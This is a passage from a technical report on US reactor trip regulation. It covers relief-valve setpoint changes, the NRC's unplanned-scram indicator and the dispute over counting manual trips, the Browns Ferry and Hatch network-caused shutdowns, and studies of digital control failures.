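Equipment faults could also open the valve regardless of the trip setpoint. The NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability* lists Three Mile Island 2 and Crystal River 3 in Florida as notable cases of a stuck relief valve. The Crystal River failure happened in 1980, when the new settings were already in force.

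### After the approval

After the 1986 evaluations, each utility still had to apply to amend its licence before raising the setpoint, although it could cite the approved reports instead of repeating the analysis. In June 1986 the Florida Power Corporation's *Technical Specification Change Request No. 145* (1986) proposed raising the setpoint at Crystal River 3 from 2,300 to 2,355 psig. Later operating limits for a Babcock and Wilcox plant also show a high-pressure trip at 2,355 psig.

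The 10% reduction in trips was a forecast, and comparing trip counts before and after the change could not confirm it, because trip rates were falling across the whole American fleet. The Babcock and Wilcox owners were also reviewing their plants more broadly, a programme assessed in the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to Babcock & Wilcox Owners Group Plant Reassessment* (1988). To isolate the effect of the setpoint, an analyst would have to look for disturbances in which pressure peaked between 2,300 and 2,355 psig and the reactor kept running.

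### When it is reasonable to raise a setpoint

At the earlier estimate of $1.3 million per trip, a 10% reduction in trips would save the owners about $690,000 per reactor each year. The owners said the change would improve safety as well as availability, and the NRC accepted that fewer trips would mean fewer demands on safety equipment.

The safety benefit is plausible but depends on the estimate of how often the relief valve would stick open. Enzinna and colleagues later estimated that each spurious trip at these plants had a 3.7 in 10 million chance of melting the core. If the same figure applies here, avoiding 0.53 trips a year would prevent about 0.2 core melts per million reactor-years. According to the owners' simulation, the higher setpoint would add about 0.4 stuck-valve leaks per million reactor-years. On these estimates, the change would improve safety unless more than half of those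 leaks melted the core.

At a rate of one valve opening per 180 high-pressure trips, the change would add about 200 leaks per million reactor-years. It would improve safety only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 of those leaks melted the core. If operators failed to close the block valve only 5% of the time, and only the leaks they failed to stop were counted, that threshold would rise to about 1 in 50. The evidence that the change met the NRC's 5% requirement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made the plants safer.

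A setpoint can lose its protective value if owners raise it a little after each inconvenient trip and nobody checks the total change. The Babcock and Wilcox owners had a stronger case for raising theirs because they were returning to a setting that the plants' original safety analyses already covered, and they kept the 1979 change that did most to protect the relief valve. They also had five years of operating data with the lower setpoint, including measurements of the overshoot that would matter most at the higher one.

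The owners' published analysis let others test the argument and see where it would fail. In the owners' simulation, high-pressure trips at a setpoint of 2,375 psig would open the relief valve about 0.028 times per reactor-year, adding roughly a third to the openings from all other causes. Anyone who later proposed raising the setpoint another 20 psi would have had to explain that increase.

The NRC's requirements also predated the application by five years, so the owners could not choose a standard to fit their results. Review by someone without a financial interest made a difference, since the Franklin Research Center's estimate of operator openings was about five times the owners'. But the NRC staff repeated the claim about twelve avoidable turbine trips without noticing that half of them began below 20% power, and described the leak requirement in two different ways within three days.

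In approving the change, the staff also acknowledged that the results were uncertain and asked owners to report any significant deviation from them as plants gained experience with the new settings. They did not define "significant" or say when a plant would have to return to 2,300 psig. However, a separate rule already required owners to report relief valve failures promptly and to list every demand on the valve in monthly or annual reports. If the valve had begun to open after high-pressure trips, those reports would have given the NRC evidence that the simulation was wrong.

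## The scram count as a performance indicator and the fear of discouraging manual trips

Since April 2000 the NRC has graded American power reactors partly on how often they trip. A poor grade brings extra inspections, which gives owners another reason to prevent unneeded trips. But the count includes trips that operators start manually, and industry bodies feared that an operator might hesitate to trip the reactor when necessary, to protect the plant's record.

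### How the NRC scores trips

The grades are part of the Reactor Oversight Process, which combines inspection findings with indicators that owners report each quarter. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) defines the main trip indicator, "unplanned scrams per 7,000 critical hours", as

value = (unplanned trips × 7,000) / critical hours,

where both quantities cover the previous four quarters. A reactor that runs for 80% of a year accumulates about 7,000 critical hours, so the value is roughly the number of trips in a typical year. Automatic and manual trips count equally.

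| Value | Colour | Basis for the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3.0 | Green | None |
| Above 3.0 | White | About 95% of plants had stayed below it |
| Above 6.0 | Yellow | Adds 1 in 100,000 a year to the chance of core damage |
| Above 25.0 | Red | Adds 1 in 10,000 a year to the chance of core damage |

Three trips in 8,000 critical hours give 2.6, which is Green, while the same number in 6,000 hours gives 3.5, which is White. The dividing line is 7,000 hours. A fourth trip always turns the indicator White, because even a reactor that ran for all 8,760 hours of the year would score 3.2.

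The NRC set the White threshold using the highest value each plant had recorded, which the trade association NEI supplied, and picked a round number that about 95% of plants had not exceeded. It rejected a threshold based on the average and standard deviation because a few very poor plants could have raised it. For the Yellow and Red thresholds, analysts increased the trip rate in plants' risk models until the calculated frequency of core damage had risen by the chosen amount.

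A reactor would have to trip about once every 12 days of operation to reach the Red threshold, so the threshold may never matter. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Reactor Oversight Process Improvements* (1999), Commissioner Dicus objected that the staff themselves considered such a value realistically unachievable, and asked for meaningful thresholds. However, San Onofre 3 had exceeded it in 1983, when it tripped at a rate of about 84 per 7,000 hours. The average American reactor that year had a rate of about 8 per 7,000 hours, which would have been Yellow.

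The White threshold can produce false alarms. At the recent average of 0.43 trips per reactor per year, about 1 reactor in 100 would have three or more trips in any four quarters by chance, even if all plants were equally well run. In a fleet of 95, that is roughly one reactor at any time, and it would turn White if it had also been shut down for enough of the year.

### What a White or Yellow result brings

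Callaway, a single-reactor plant in Missouri, had three unplanned trips in 2020. *NRC Reactor Assessments Show All But Two Units In Top Performance Category* (Dalton, 2022) reported that the NRC told the owner early in 2021 that it had moved the plant from the top category of oversight to the second, called "regulatory response". If those were its only trips in the four quarters, Callaway must have been critical for fewer than 7,000 hours, and it would have stayed Green with the same trips and a shorter outage.

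The second category brings additional inspections and checks on the owner's repairs, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. In *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2021), the NRC tells inspectors to confirm that the owner understands the problem's root causes and extent and has acted promptly to stop it recurring. Under draft rules attached to *Reactor Oversight Process Summary of Public Meeting Held on June 14, 2000* (Spector, 2000), the inspection should go ahead even if the indicator has returned to Green.

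A Yellow result leads to a more extensive inspection. The NRC's *Grand Gulf Nuclear Station* (2021) describes one that inspectors completed in September 2021, after the Mississippi plant reported a Yellow trip indicator. The NRC's assessment programme also allows for meetings with senior managers and, in extreme cases, an order to shut the plant down.

A White result does not prove that a plant is badly run. When the NRC tested its proposed indicators on 17 reactors that it had already judged in other ways, Callaway was one of three in the "superior" group. Together, the indicators separated superior plants from poor ones but were less effective for those in between. Unplanned power changes and safety system failures, rather than trips, matched the NRC's earlier judgements most closely. The supplemental inspection is therefore a sensible response, because inspectors look for the cause before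 the NRC decides whether to take stronger action.

### The warning from the industry's own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the nuclear industry created to assess its own plants, also encouraged utilities to set targets for reducing trips. But the counts it collected included only automatic trips, and it wanted managers, not the regulator, to use them.

The difference in counting had already caused a dispute in 1984, when an NRC official said that the average had risen from 5.5 trips per plant in 1980–82 to 6.5 in 1983. INPO replied that the first figure covered only automatic trips, while the second included manual trips and others during start-up tests. Counted consistently, automatic trips had fallen.

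INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the NRC in July 1985 that pressure to reduce trips could lead an operator to make the wrong decision. INPO followed with a longer letter on 8 September 1989. James Taylor, then the NRC's acting executive director for operations, sent it to the commissioners with a proposed answer (Taylor, 1989, *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators*).

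Pate compared the NRC with the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires certain equipment to work before a flight but does not press pilots to take off. In Pate's view, a regulator that praised a plant for tripping less often was pressing operators to keep the reactor running. Pate also feared that technicians might adjust instruments less cautiously. INPO asked the NRC to stop emphasising the number of trips and to stop tracking manual trips.

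INPO had some evidence that regulators were applying this pressure. Of 61 recent NRC assessments of plants, 37 mentioned automatic trips or the trip rate, and in some the NRC told the owner to reduce trips. INPO had much weaker evidence that operators had responded badly. It knew of several events since early 1988 in which operators had been slow to order a trip, and said that the NRC had emphasised trip trends at most of the plants involved. But the NRC emphasised trip trends at most plants anyway, so this overlap does little to show that the emphasis caused the delays. Pate acknowledged that nobody could attribute the delays directly to NRC pressure.

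The NRC replied on 27 October 1989 that it knew of no case in which its indicators had led a plant to act unsafely. It added that its indicator programme already excluded manual trips so that operators would not hesitate to make them. The NRC would still collect and study reports of manual trips, because they can reveal serious faults. For example, the investigation of a manual trip at Salem 1 on 25 February 1983 uncovered both of that plant's breaker failures. The first had occurred three days earlier, but an inadequate review of that day's manual trip had missed it.

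The reply also pointed out that if only automatic trips were counted, a plant could lower its count by having operators trip the reactor just before the automatic system did. The plant's record could then improve while the number of disturbances stayed the same or even rose. The NRC had seen only one possible instance of this.

A month later the NRC issued *Revised Guidance on the Use of Performance Indicators* (1989), which all its employees had to follow. The agency had promised INPO clearer guidance but had not agreed to stop using trip counts.

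### How manual trips entered the count

The oversight process that the NRC designed in 1998 and 1999 reversed the earlier policy and counted both manual and automatic trips. The NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000) records the argument for counting both. Commissioner Merrifield recalled a meeting a year earlier at which NRC staff, NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had all agreed that manual and automatic trips carry the same risk, and none of them had worried about the effect on operators.

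NEI changed its position on 13 March 2000, less than three weeks before the process was due to start, and asked the NRC to leave manual trips out of the count. Merrifield was surprised, because he had raised the question with many plant managers and had not heard this concern. Chairman Meserve noted that NEI's representative had not mentioned it at a public meeting a few days before. All five commissioners voted to include manual trips at the start and review the matter later. Commissioner Diaz, who had worried about the issue for several years, wanted the staff to concentrate on what had caused an operator to trip the reactor.

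The objection was late but logically sound. The table shows what each way of counting adds to a plant's record when an operator must decide how to respond to a disturbance.

| Outcome | All trips counted | Only automatic trips counted |
|---|---|---|
| The operator trips the reactor | 1 | 0 |
| The operator waits and the automatic system trips it | 1 | 1 |
| The operator waits and the plant recovers | 0 | 0 |

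When all trips count, waiting never adds more to the count than tripping by hand, and it may add less. If the operator thinks there is a 70% chance that the automatic system will act anyway, waiting adds an average of 0.7 to the count and a manual trip adds 1. When only automatic trips count, waiting still adds 0.7 but a manual trip adds nothing. Counting all trips therefore gives the operator a slight reason to wait, while counting only automatic trips gives a stronger reason to trip early.

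Tripping too early is usually safer than tripping too late, which favours INPO's method. But that method would also encourage some unneeded trips and keep them out of the record, so the NRC could miss both the trips and their causes.

The incentive to wait also depends on a plant's recent history. The first trip in a year has no regulatory consequence by itself, although it uses up some of the allowance, but a fourth brings an inspection. Any hesitation the indicator causes should therefore be strongest at plants with several recent trips, which may also have the most equipment problems.

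### Replacement indicators and the 2000–2001 pilot

The NRC's April draft, *Initiating Event Performance Indicator Task Force* (2000), sought an indicator that would not discourage an operator from ordering a trip. On 19 May the heads of NEI, INPO and the World Association of Nuclear Operators wrote jointly to Meserve. Their letter is listed in the NRC's *Use of Manual Scrams as Part of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process* (2008). The NRC replied to three people, including Pate, who now chaired the world association.

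NEI's first proposal, which Spector attached to the June minutes, was to count "conditions requiring rapid reactor shutdowns". These included a measured quantity that had passed or was about to pass its setpoint, and any situation where the plant's procedures called for a rapid shutdown. The count would then depend on the state of the plant rather than the operator's choice, so an operator could not lower it by ignoring such a condition.

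The draft did not apply this idea. Its formula still counted shutdowns, and it defined a rapid shutdown as one that stopped the chain reaction within 15 minutes after the condition arose, so a long enough delay would have kept the event out of the count.

By October the wording had changed again. The version in the NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram and Unplanned Scram with Loss of Normal Heat Removal* (2000) counted "unplanned reactor shutdowns" by any means, including control rods and boron, a neutron absorber that operators can add to the water. A shutdown counted only if the reactor went from critical to shut down within 15 minutes of the operators starting to insert rods or boron. The formula was otherwise the same. Reactors with fewer than 2,400 critical hours received no value, because a single shutdown could turn them White.

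This version no longer used the word "scram", but it still counted the operator's decision to shut down. Someone could still protect the plant's record by waiting to shut down.

The NRC tested it for six months from October 2000, together with a replacement for a second indicator that covered more serious trips. The participants were volunteers, with 21 reactors at 12 stations on the list. The agency set five criteria in advance:

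- whether the new trip count differed from the old one
- whether the second indicator gave comparable data and matched the expected frequency of such events
- whether owners could report accurately without much clarification
- whether the change would reduce unintended consequences without creating others
- whether it would add to the work of reporting

The NRC (2002) reported that the old and new trip counts captured the same eight trips. Its staff then reviewed all 92 trips that the industry reported in 2000 and found that the new indicator would probably have missed 13 of them (14%). A simple clarification would have captured six of the 13, but a working group of NRC and industry representatives tried and failed to write one that would capture the other seven.

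These two findings are compatible. If the new indicator misses 14% of trips, it still has about a 30% chance of capturing every trip in a random sample of eight. The larger review was the better test of completeness, and it gave the NRC a good reason not to adopt the new wording.

The NRC concluded that the replacement indicator did not resolve the original concern about operators and would probably increase any potential for unintended consequences. It kept the existing indicator and continued to count manual trips.

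That conclusion came from examining the definitions, because the pilot could not have tested operators' behaviour. The NRC kept grading the participating plants by the old indicator and applied no thresholds to the new one, so operators at those plants still had the same reason to avoid a manual trip. Even if the incentives had changed, eight trips would have been far too few to reveal an effect.

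The pilot also left out the simplest alternative, NEI's original request to exclude manual trips. The NRC would have had to weigh any benefit to operators' decisions against the loss of information. That loss would be larger today because operators now order a larger share of trips.

### From lost heat removal to complicated trips

The second indicator began as "scrams with loss of normal heat removal". It covered three years instead of one and counted trips in which the plant could no longer remove decay heat through the condenser. In March 2000 the NRC lowered the White threshold from four such trips to two, after reviewing past data.

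Owners had difficulty deciding what counted as a loss. The NRC expected about 2.4 cases at the pilot plants in six months, based on past event rates. Owners following the existing guidance had reported none, but the revised definition captured two events, both of which should have counted. The NRC adopted the clearer definition in January 2002 even though it rejected the replacement indicators.

Questions about the definition continued, and in July 2007 the NRC replaced the indicator with "unplanned scrams with complications". Owners now work through a flow chart covering six matters:

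- whether the control rods shut the reactor down properly
- whether the turbine tripped, or in a boiling-water reactor, whether pressure stayed under control
- whether the emergency electrical supplies had power
- whether emergency injection of water started
- whether main feedwater remained available
- whether operators needed further emergency procedures

A plant is rated White if it has more than one complicated trip in four quarters. The count has no Yellow or Red threshold because the NRC could not tie it directly to the risk of core damage.

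The NRC checked the new indicator against events it had already identified as serious, using its accident precursor programme for 2003 to mid-2004 and special inspections for 2005 to mid-2006. The indicator flagged every trip for which there was enough information. On data from 1995 to 2000, it would have rated about 5% of the industry White. It therefore seems to catch serious trips without marking a large share of plants, although a check on a few years of events provides little evidence about rare kinds of failure.

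Disagreements continued despite the flow chart. NEI's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) lists rulings on individual cases. For example, trips at Wolf Creek in Kansas counted as complicated, while one at Robinson in South Carolina did not.

### The 2026 proposal to drop the second indicator

In April 2026, NEI proposed abolishing the indicator for complicated trips. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, argues that the indicator only relabels events that the main trip indicator already counts. NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned trip and separately assess the risk of the more serious ones, so the NRC already knows what happened by the time the indicator turns White.

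NEI also objects to the work the indicator requires. Four of the eight questions about indicator rules that owners had sent to the NRC since 2022 were about this indicator. Differences in reactor design make the flow chart harder to apply, particularly at the AP1000, a newer reactor whose safety systems rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of pumps. NEI cites the ADVANCE Act, which directs the NRC to remove duplicate oversight activities, and an executive order on reducing regulatory burden.

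The claim of duplication is only partly right. Two complicated trips in 8,000 critical hours give a value of 1.75 on the main indicator, which is well inside Green. The same two trips turn the second indicator White and trigger a supplemental inspection, even if the NRC has not identified a failing by the owner. Without the second indicator, the NRC would have to reach the same result through an inspection finding, which requires such a failing.

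Riti's complaint that the threshold has no basis in risk is also weaker than it sounds, because the White threshold for the main trip indicator came from industry norms too. Only that indicator's higher thresholds came from risk models. The NRC's comparison with known serious events also gives the second indicator some support.

NEI has a better case on early warning and inspectors' time. Complicated trips are rare and obvious, so counting them is unlikely to reveal a problem early. The rule also often needs interpretation, which takes time that inspectors could spend on the plant. Whether the indicator is worth keeping depends on how often it has led to an inspection that would not otherwise have happened, and the white paper gives no figure for this.

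NEI also argues for dropping the second indicator because the main one, which NEI tried to change in 2000, already covers all unplanned trips, "manual and automatic". If the NRC dropped the second indicator and later excluded manual trips from the main one, a complicated trip ordered by an operator would not be counted in either.

### Whether operators trip less readily

Manual trips have become rarer since 1983, although their share of all trips has risen. Their number could have fallen because better equipment gave operators fewer reasons to act, or because operators became more hesitant. The totals are consistent with both explanations, so the rising share does not rule out reluctance.

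A small effect would be very hard to see in trip counts. American operators have manually tripped reactors about 20 times a year since 2011. If the indicator discouraged one manual trip in ten, the count would fall by two, but random variation typically moves it by four or five from one year to the next. An analyst would need almost 40 years of data before the change and as many after it to detect the difference with reasonable confidence, and much else would have changed in that time.

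Other indicators provide clearer evidence that measurement can change behaviour. INPO's 1989 letter described a station where an NRC regional office had pressed for a smaller maintenance backlog. Staff became reluctant to report defects, and INPO's inspectors found an unusually large share of the plant's problems missing from the work system. The NRC staff had independently found plants manipulating such measures, especially where owners had set targets and compared themselves with one another.

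The evidence on unplanned power changes is less clear. The NRC counts large power reductions that begin within 72 hours of discovering a problem, and in 2000 it worried that plants might keep running with a fault until the 72 hours had passed. NEI answered that there was "no firm evidence" of this. It also reported the industry's concern that plants might put off useful maintenance to avoid a power reduction that would count.

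Manipulation should be less likely with trips than with maintenance backlogs. Delaying a trip may damage the reactor within minutes, and the plant's instruments record the delay. Failing to file a work request carries a much smaller and less visible risk. The maintenance case therefore makes INPO's fear plausible but cannot show how often it comes true in a control room.

None of this settles whether the trip indicator has made operators hesitate. Stronger evidence would come from measuring how long operators took, in individual events, to order a trip once their procedures called for one. Investigators could compare these times between plants close to the White threshold and plants well below it, and between events before and after April 2000, when manual trips began to count. Simulator exercises could test the same question without waiting for real disturbances.

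Some hesitation by operators would matter less where the automatic system also protects against the danger. The NRC's estimate of 5.5 missed trips per million demands at Westinghouse reactors assumes that operators fail to act once in 100 demands. If hesitation doubled that failure rate, the total would rise only to about 5.7 per million. If operators failed half the time, it would rise to nearly 14 per million.

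That calculation leaves out situations in which no automatic trip is due, such as a fire or a slowly failing pump that has not yet pushed any measured quantity past its setpoint. In those situations only the operator can shut the reactor down early, so a small reluctance to trip it could do more harm.

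## Browns Ferry 2006 and Hatch 2008: shutdowns caused by plant networks

In August 2006, heavy traffic on a computer network stopped both pumps that circulate water through the core of Browns Ferry 3, and the operators had to trip the reactor. In March 2008, a software update on an office computer led to an automatic trip at Hatch 2 in Georgia. The owner's notice to the NRC shows that the Hatch reactor was losing water, although press coverage described the trip as a false alarm.

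### Browns Ferry 3, 19 August 2006

In a boiling-water reactor such as Browns Ferry 3, recirculation pumps push water up through the core. An electronic drive with its own controller sets the speed of each pump. At Browns Ferry 3, both drive controllers were on the same plant network as the controller for the condensate demineraliser, which cleans the water before it returns to the reactor.

The loss of both pumps left the core with high power and low flow. The NRC's *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007) explains that a boiling-water reactor may become unstable in this condition. Steam slows neutrons less effectively than water, so a change in the amount of steam changes the power, which changes the amount of steam again. At low flow, this feedback can make the power swing up and down. Plants generally avoid running in this condition,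 and the procedures at Browns Ferry required a manual trip.

Investigators found that neither pump controller was responding. Operators had to cycle the control power and reset the controllers before restarting the drives. The demineraliser's controller had failed at the same moment, even though it was dual redundant.

The network used Ethernet, the most common technology for connecting devices within a building. On a basic Ethernet network, every device receives each broadcast packet of data and must spend time reading it, even if the packet is meant for another device. Too many packets can slow a device down or make it stop responding.

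Even a slow network can carry enough packets to do this. The one at Browns Ferry ran at 10 megabits per second, which is enough for about 14,900 of the smallest Ethernet packets every second, or one every 67 microseconds. A controller that needed 100 microseconds to read each packet would fall steadily behind and have no time left to control its pump.

Site staff tested the pump controllers and confirmed that the existing network could carry enough traffic to make them fail. The owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), concluded that excessive traffic was the root cause.

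TVA could not establish where the traffic came from. The demineraliser's controller might have failed first and flooded the network, since a faulty device can transmit continuously, or another source might have disabled all three controllers. Information from the manufacturer of the demineraliser's controller supported the second explanation. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist consulted on the case, told IT World Canada that he suspected faulty networking code in the controllers.

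Before restarting the reactor, TVA disconnected the failed devices from the network. It also disconnected the pump controllers at Browns Ferry 2, which had not failed. It then developed a firewall to limit the traffic reaching vulnerable devices, and installed one on each unit's pump and demineraliser controllers.

This remedy should work whatever the source of the traffic, so TVA did not have to identify the source first. But a firewall does not repair faulty code. If Byres was right, an unusual pattern of packets within the permitted limit might still lock up a controller.

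### Whether the Browns Ferry trip was needed

The trip was needed, not spurious, because the core had lost its forced flow after control equipment failed. The NRC said the event had "unnecessarily challenged" the plant's safety systems. That is true of the network fault, but tripping the reactor was the right response once the pumps had stopped.

No one can be sure that the core would have become unstable if the operators had waited. The procedure specified the response in advance, which also left operators less room to hesitate out of concern for the plant's trip count.

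Waiting might not have prevented a trip. According to the NRC, the sudden loss of even one recirculation pump can cause the protection system to shut the reactor down. On another occasion, Browns Ferry 3 lost both pumps after a brief interruption to their power supply. The reactor tripped automatically when the water level had dropped about 40 inches, according to the Times Free Press' *TVA Browns Ferry nuclear reactor shuts down after pumps fail*.

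The NRC's *Event Notification Report for September 13, 2025* (2025) describes a more recent case in which another reactor lost both recirculation pumps at 70% power during a test of its main turbine. The operators tripped the reactor by hand.

### Hatch 2, 7 March 2008

The best-known account of the Hatch trip is Krebs's Washington Post article, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2008). An engineer from Southern Company, which managed the plant's technology, updated software on a business network computer that monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems.

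The update was designed to synchronise data between the two systems. When the office computer restarted, it also reset the data on the control system. The engineer had not known that the software synchronised the data, or that restarting one machine would reset the other.

Company spokeswoman Carrie Phillips told Krebs that staff looking for cyber vulnerabilities had already found that the systems were communicating, but had not yet corrected this when the reactor tripped. Engineers later physically removed all network connections between the affected servers.

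The shutdown lasted 48 hours. Joe Weiss, a control-system security consultant, estimated that replacement power cost about $1 million a day, or $2 million in total. That is somewhat more than the $1.3 million estimated earlier for a two-day shutdown of a 1,000-megawatt reactor.

Krebs wrote, citing a report filed with the NRC, that the plant's safety systems responded to the missing data as if the water that cools the fuel had dropped. If so, the trip was spurious, and restarting an office computer had fed false readings to the protection system, which would be much more serious than the loss of an ordinary control system.

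### Whether the water level fell

The owner notified the NRC less than three hours after the trip. According to the notice, published in the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), the reactor was at full power when it lost its feedwater supply from the condenser. The water level then fell, and the reactor tripped. The notice gives water levels relative to a fixed reference point called instrument zero.

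| Water level | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 inches above zero | The reactor tripped automatically |
| 35 inches below zero | Two backup systems started to inject water |
| About 60 inches below zero | The level reached its lowest point |
| About 150 inches below zero | The top of the fuel, which stayed covered |

At its lowest point, the water was still about 90 inches above the fuel. The backup systems restored the level, though the flow from one of them oscillated until operators took manual control.

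The owner gave the loss of feedwater as the cause of the low water level and reported the start of the backup systems as a valid actuation, meaning a response to a real plant condition. This is stronger evidence that the trip signal was real than the drop in level from 3 inches above zero to 60 inches below. The drop does not prove this by itself, because the level in a boiling-water reactor falls after any trip from power as steam bubbles in the water collapse.

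In a 1994 filing, Georgia Power had already identified a signal at Hatch as false. *False Low Reactor Water Level Signal Results in Automatic Actuation* describes an erroneous reading at Hatch 2 during a refuelling outage, which set off safety equipment although the water level had not fallen.

The notice therefore contradicts the claim that the safety systems misread missing data. It does not contradict the rest of Krebs's account, because the owner was still investigating why the feedwater had stopped. The two sources are otherwise consistent if the reset disrupted ordinary control equipment that the feedwater supply depended on. That equipment may well have responded wrongly to missing data, but the water level had really fallen by the time the protection system acted.

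On this reading, the Hatch trip was also a needed trip caused by failed control equipment. The level was really falling, so the protection system needed no change, and cutting the link between the networks dealt with the cause. If the protection system had misread missing data, engineers would have had to change how it handled a lost signal.

The incident also shows that a fault in an office can become an initiating event. The reactor lost its normal water supply and depended on backup systems, one of which needed an operator's attention.

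### Why voting could not have prevented either trip

Voting protects against a channel that differs from the others because it is wrong, but at Hatch the channels that signaled a trip were correct.

Better voting logic would only have made the trip more certain, because a reliable protection system has to trip once the water level passes the setpoint.

At Browns Ferry, the operators shut down the reactor before the voting logic had any effect. If they had waited, the channels would have been measuring the effects of a real loss of flow.

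The redundancy that failed was in the plant's control equipment. Suppose each of two pump controllers locks up independently once in ten years and takes an hour to restart. Both would be down together about once in 440,000 years. If they share a network, and excess traffic floods it and disables both controllers once every 20 years, they will fail together at least that often. Making the controllers more reliable would have almost no effect on this rate unless it also helped them withstand the traffic.

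A second pump also gives limited protection against a trip, because losing either pump can be enough to cause one. Putting the pump controllers on separate networks would stop one flood of traffic from disabling both pumps, but a flood on either network might still shut down the reactor. Limiting the traffic that reaches each controller is therefore a better defence.

*Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) distinguishes two ways a digital fault can have several effects. In an internal common-cause failure, redundant digital units fail together, as two processors might if they ran the same faulty program. In an external one, a digital failure affects several other parts of the plant. Browns Ferry fits the external type because trouble on one network stopped two pumps and disabled the demineraliser's controller. If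 the network traffic locked up both halves of that redundant controller, the event also included an internal common-cause failure.

Liu and colleagues recommend that risk analysts treat the two types differently. A model such as the beta-factor model assigns a probability to redundant parts failing together without representing the cause. For an external failure, analysts can usually model the connection itself. A fault tree for Browns Ferry could show the network as a single item whose failure stops both pumps. An analyst who left it out would badly underestimate the chance of losing both pumps.

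### How often digital equipment trips reactors

Liu and colleagues, from Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, looked for digital failures in the reports that owners must send the NRC after trips and other significant events. They searched the 1,580 reports from 2016 to 2023 for words such as "software", "computer" and "microprocessor". They then read each of the 206 candidates and confirmed 43 as digital failures.

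Digital failures caused 19 unexpected trips in those eight years, about 5.6% of all unexpected trips. That implies a total of about 340, or 42 a year, close to the average of 41 a year in NukeWorker's log. In a fleet of about 95 reactors, digital failures therefore tripped each reactor once every 40 years on average.

Digital failures made up 2.7% of the reports, so their share of trips was about twice their share of reports. The five systems involved most often included the digital controls for the turbine and the feedwater, where a failure can quickly force a shutdown, and the reactor protection system.

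The team also searched a larger database kept by INPO, the industry's own inspection body, which includes many failures too minor to report to the NRC.

| | Reports to the NRC, 2016–2023 | INPO database, 1997–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Records examined | 1,580 | 2,104 |
| Digital failures | 43 | 636 |
| Involving hardware | 23 (53%) | 489 (77%) |
| Involving software | 20 (47%) | 178 (28%) |

In the INPO database, 31 failures involved both hardware and software and are counted in both rows. Software accounts for a larger share of the failures reported to the NRC than of those in the INPO database, which suggests that software faults are more likely to have serious effects. The difference could also arise because the NRC reports explain failures better. In the INPO records, the cause is unknown for 89% of the hardware failures and 61% of the software failures.

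More than half of the INPO failures affected radiation monitors or the plant's main process computer. Many of these systems only provide information, so they can fail without disturbing the reactor. Lockups and loss of communication, the kinds of failure seen at Browns Ferry, recur throughout the database.

### Whether digital failures are becoming more common

Digital failures made up 1.37% of the reports to the NRC in 2016 and 5.56% in 2023. At the average of about 200 reports a year, that is an increase from only about three events to about eleven. If the true rate had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that wide between two years about 6% of the time. The annual count also rose and fell in the years between.

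The INPO database shows no similar rise. Its count of digital failures peaked at 57 in 2001 and then settled, often between 19 and 37 a year.

An earlier count also makes a steep rise less likely. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Brookhaven National Laboratory, which reviewed 618 reports to the NRC from 2005 to 2015 and found 97 relevant digital events. That is almost nine a year, compared with just over five a year in the newer study. The two teams may have used different rules for what to include, so the lower rate does not show that digital failures became rarer.

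Even a real increase in failures would not show that digital equipment was getting worse. Plants have been replacing analogue equipment as it becomes obsolete, and more digital devices will produce more failures even if their reliability stays the same. To calculate a failure rate, analysts need to know how many devices are in service and how long they have run. Neither database records this consistently.

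The keyword search could also miss a trip if the report described only its physical effects. The owner's first notice of the Hatch trip, for example, mentions low water and lost feedwater but none of the search terms that Liu and colleagues list. Reports written after an investigation should be more likely to include those terms, but only if the investigation identifies the digital cause. Borderline cases also depended on the reviewers' judgement, and the team does not report how often reviewers agreed.

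Brookhaven classed 18 of its 97 events, about 19%, as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. The earlier beta-factor examples assumed 5%, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 18 include unconfirmed cases and a failure of several devices may be more likely to be reported than a failure of one. Still, the count gives designers a reason not to assume that redundant digital devices fail independently.

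Research by the Electric Power Research Institute, also cited by Liu and colleagues, found that hardware failures, human errors and faulty procedures were more common causes in safety systems, while other digital equipment had more weaknesses in the design of its hardware and software. The Browns Ferry controllers were in this second group, and the control system at Hatch probably was too.

### What digital equipment can improve

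Digital equipment can check itself for hidden faults. In the earlier example, a channel tested every six months was out of action 2.5% of the time. If self-checks found 90% of faults immediately and the six-monthly tests found the rest, that would fall to 0.25%. This is lower than with monthly tests, and it avoids the extra handling by technicians.

Shared faults could cancel this gain. If 5% of failures in a two-out-of-four system affect every channel, reducing the time each channel is out of action from 2.5% to 0.25% cuts missed trips from about 1,300 to 125 per million demands. If identical software raised that 5% to 50%, missed trips would rise back to about 1,250 per million.

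Software makes shared faults more likely because it does not wear out at random. *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2017) explains that software fails when particular conditions trigger an existing defect. The failure recurs if those conditions return, and it can affect every channel that runs the same program.

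Chu and colleagues tried to measure how reliably a digital system would signal a reactor trip. They chose one that controls an experiment in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho and used the reactor's risk model to select accidents in which the system would have to act. A computer simulation calculated the changes in pressure, temperature and flow during each accident. The team then fed the simulated readings to the real equipment and recorded whether it produced a trip signal.

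In 10,000 tests, the team found no software defect and no random hardware failure. One apparent failure did not recur, and the team traced it to the test equipment. A few trip signals came early or late, probably because of small errors in the modules that convert analogue signals.

Ten thousand tests without a failure give 95% confidence that a system's chance of failure is below about 1 in 3,300 under the conditions tested. It would take about 136,000 tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a system is as reliable as the Westinghouse one, at 22 failures per million demands.

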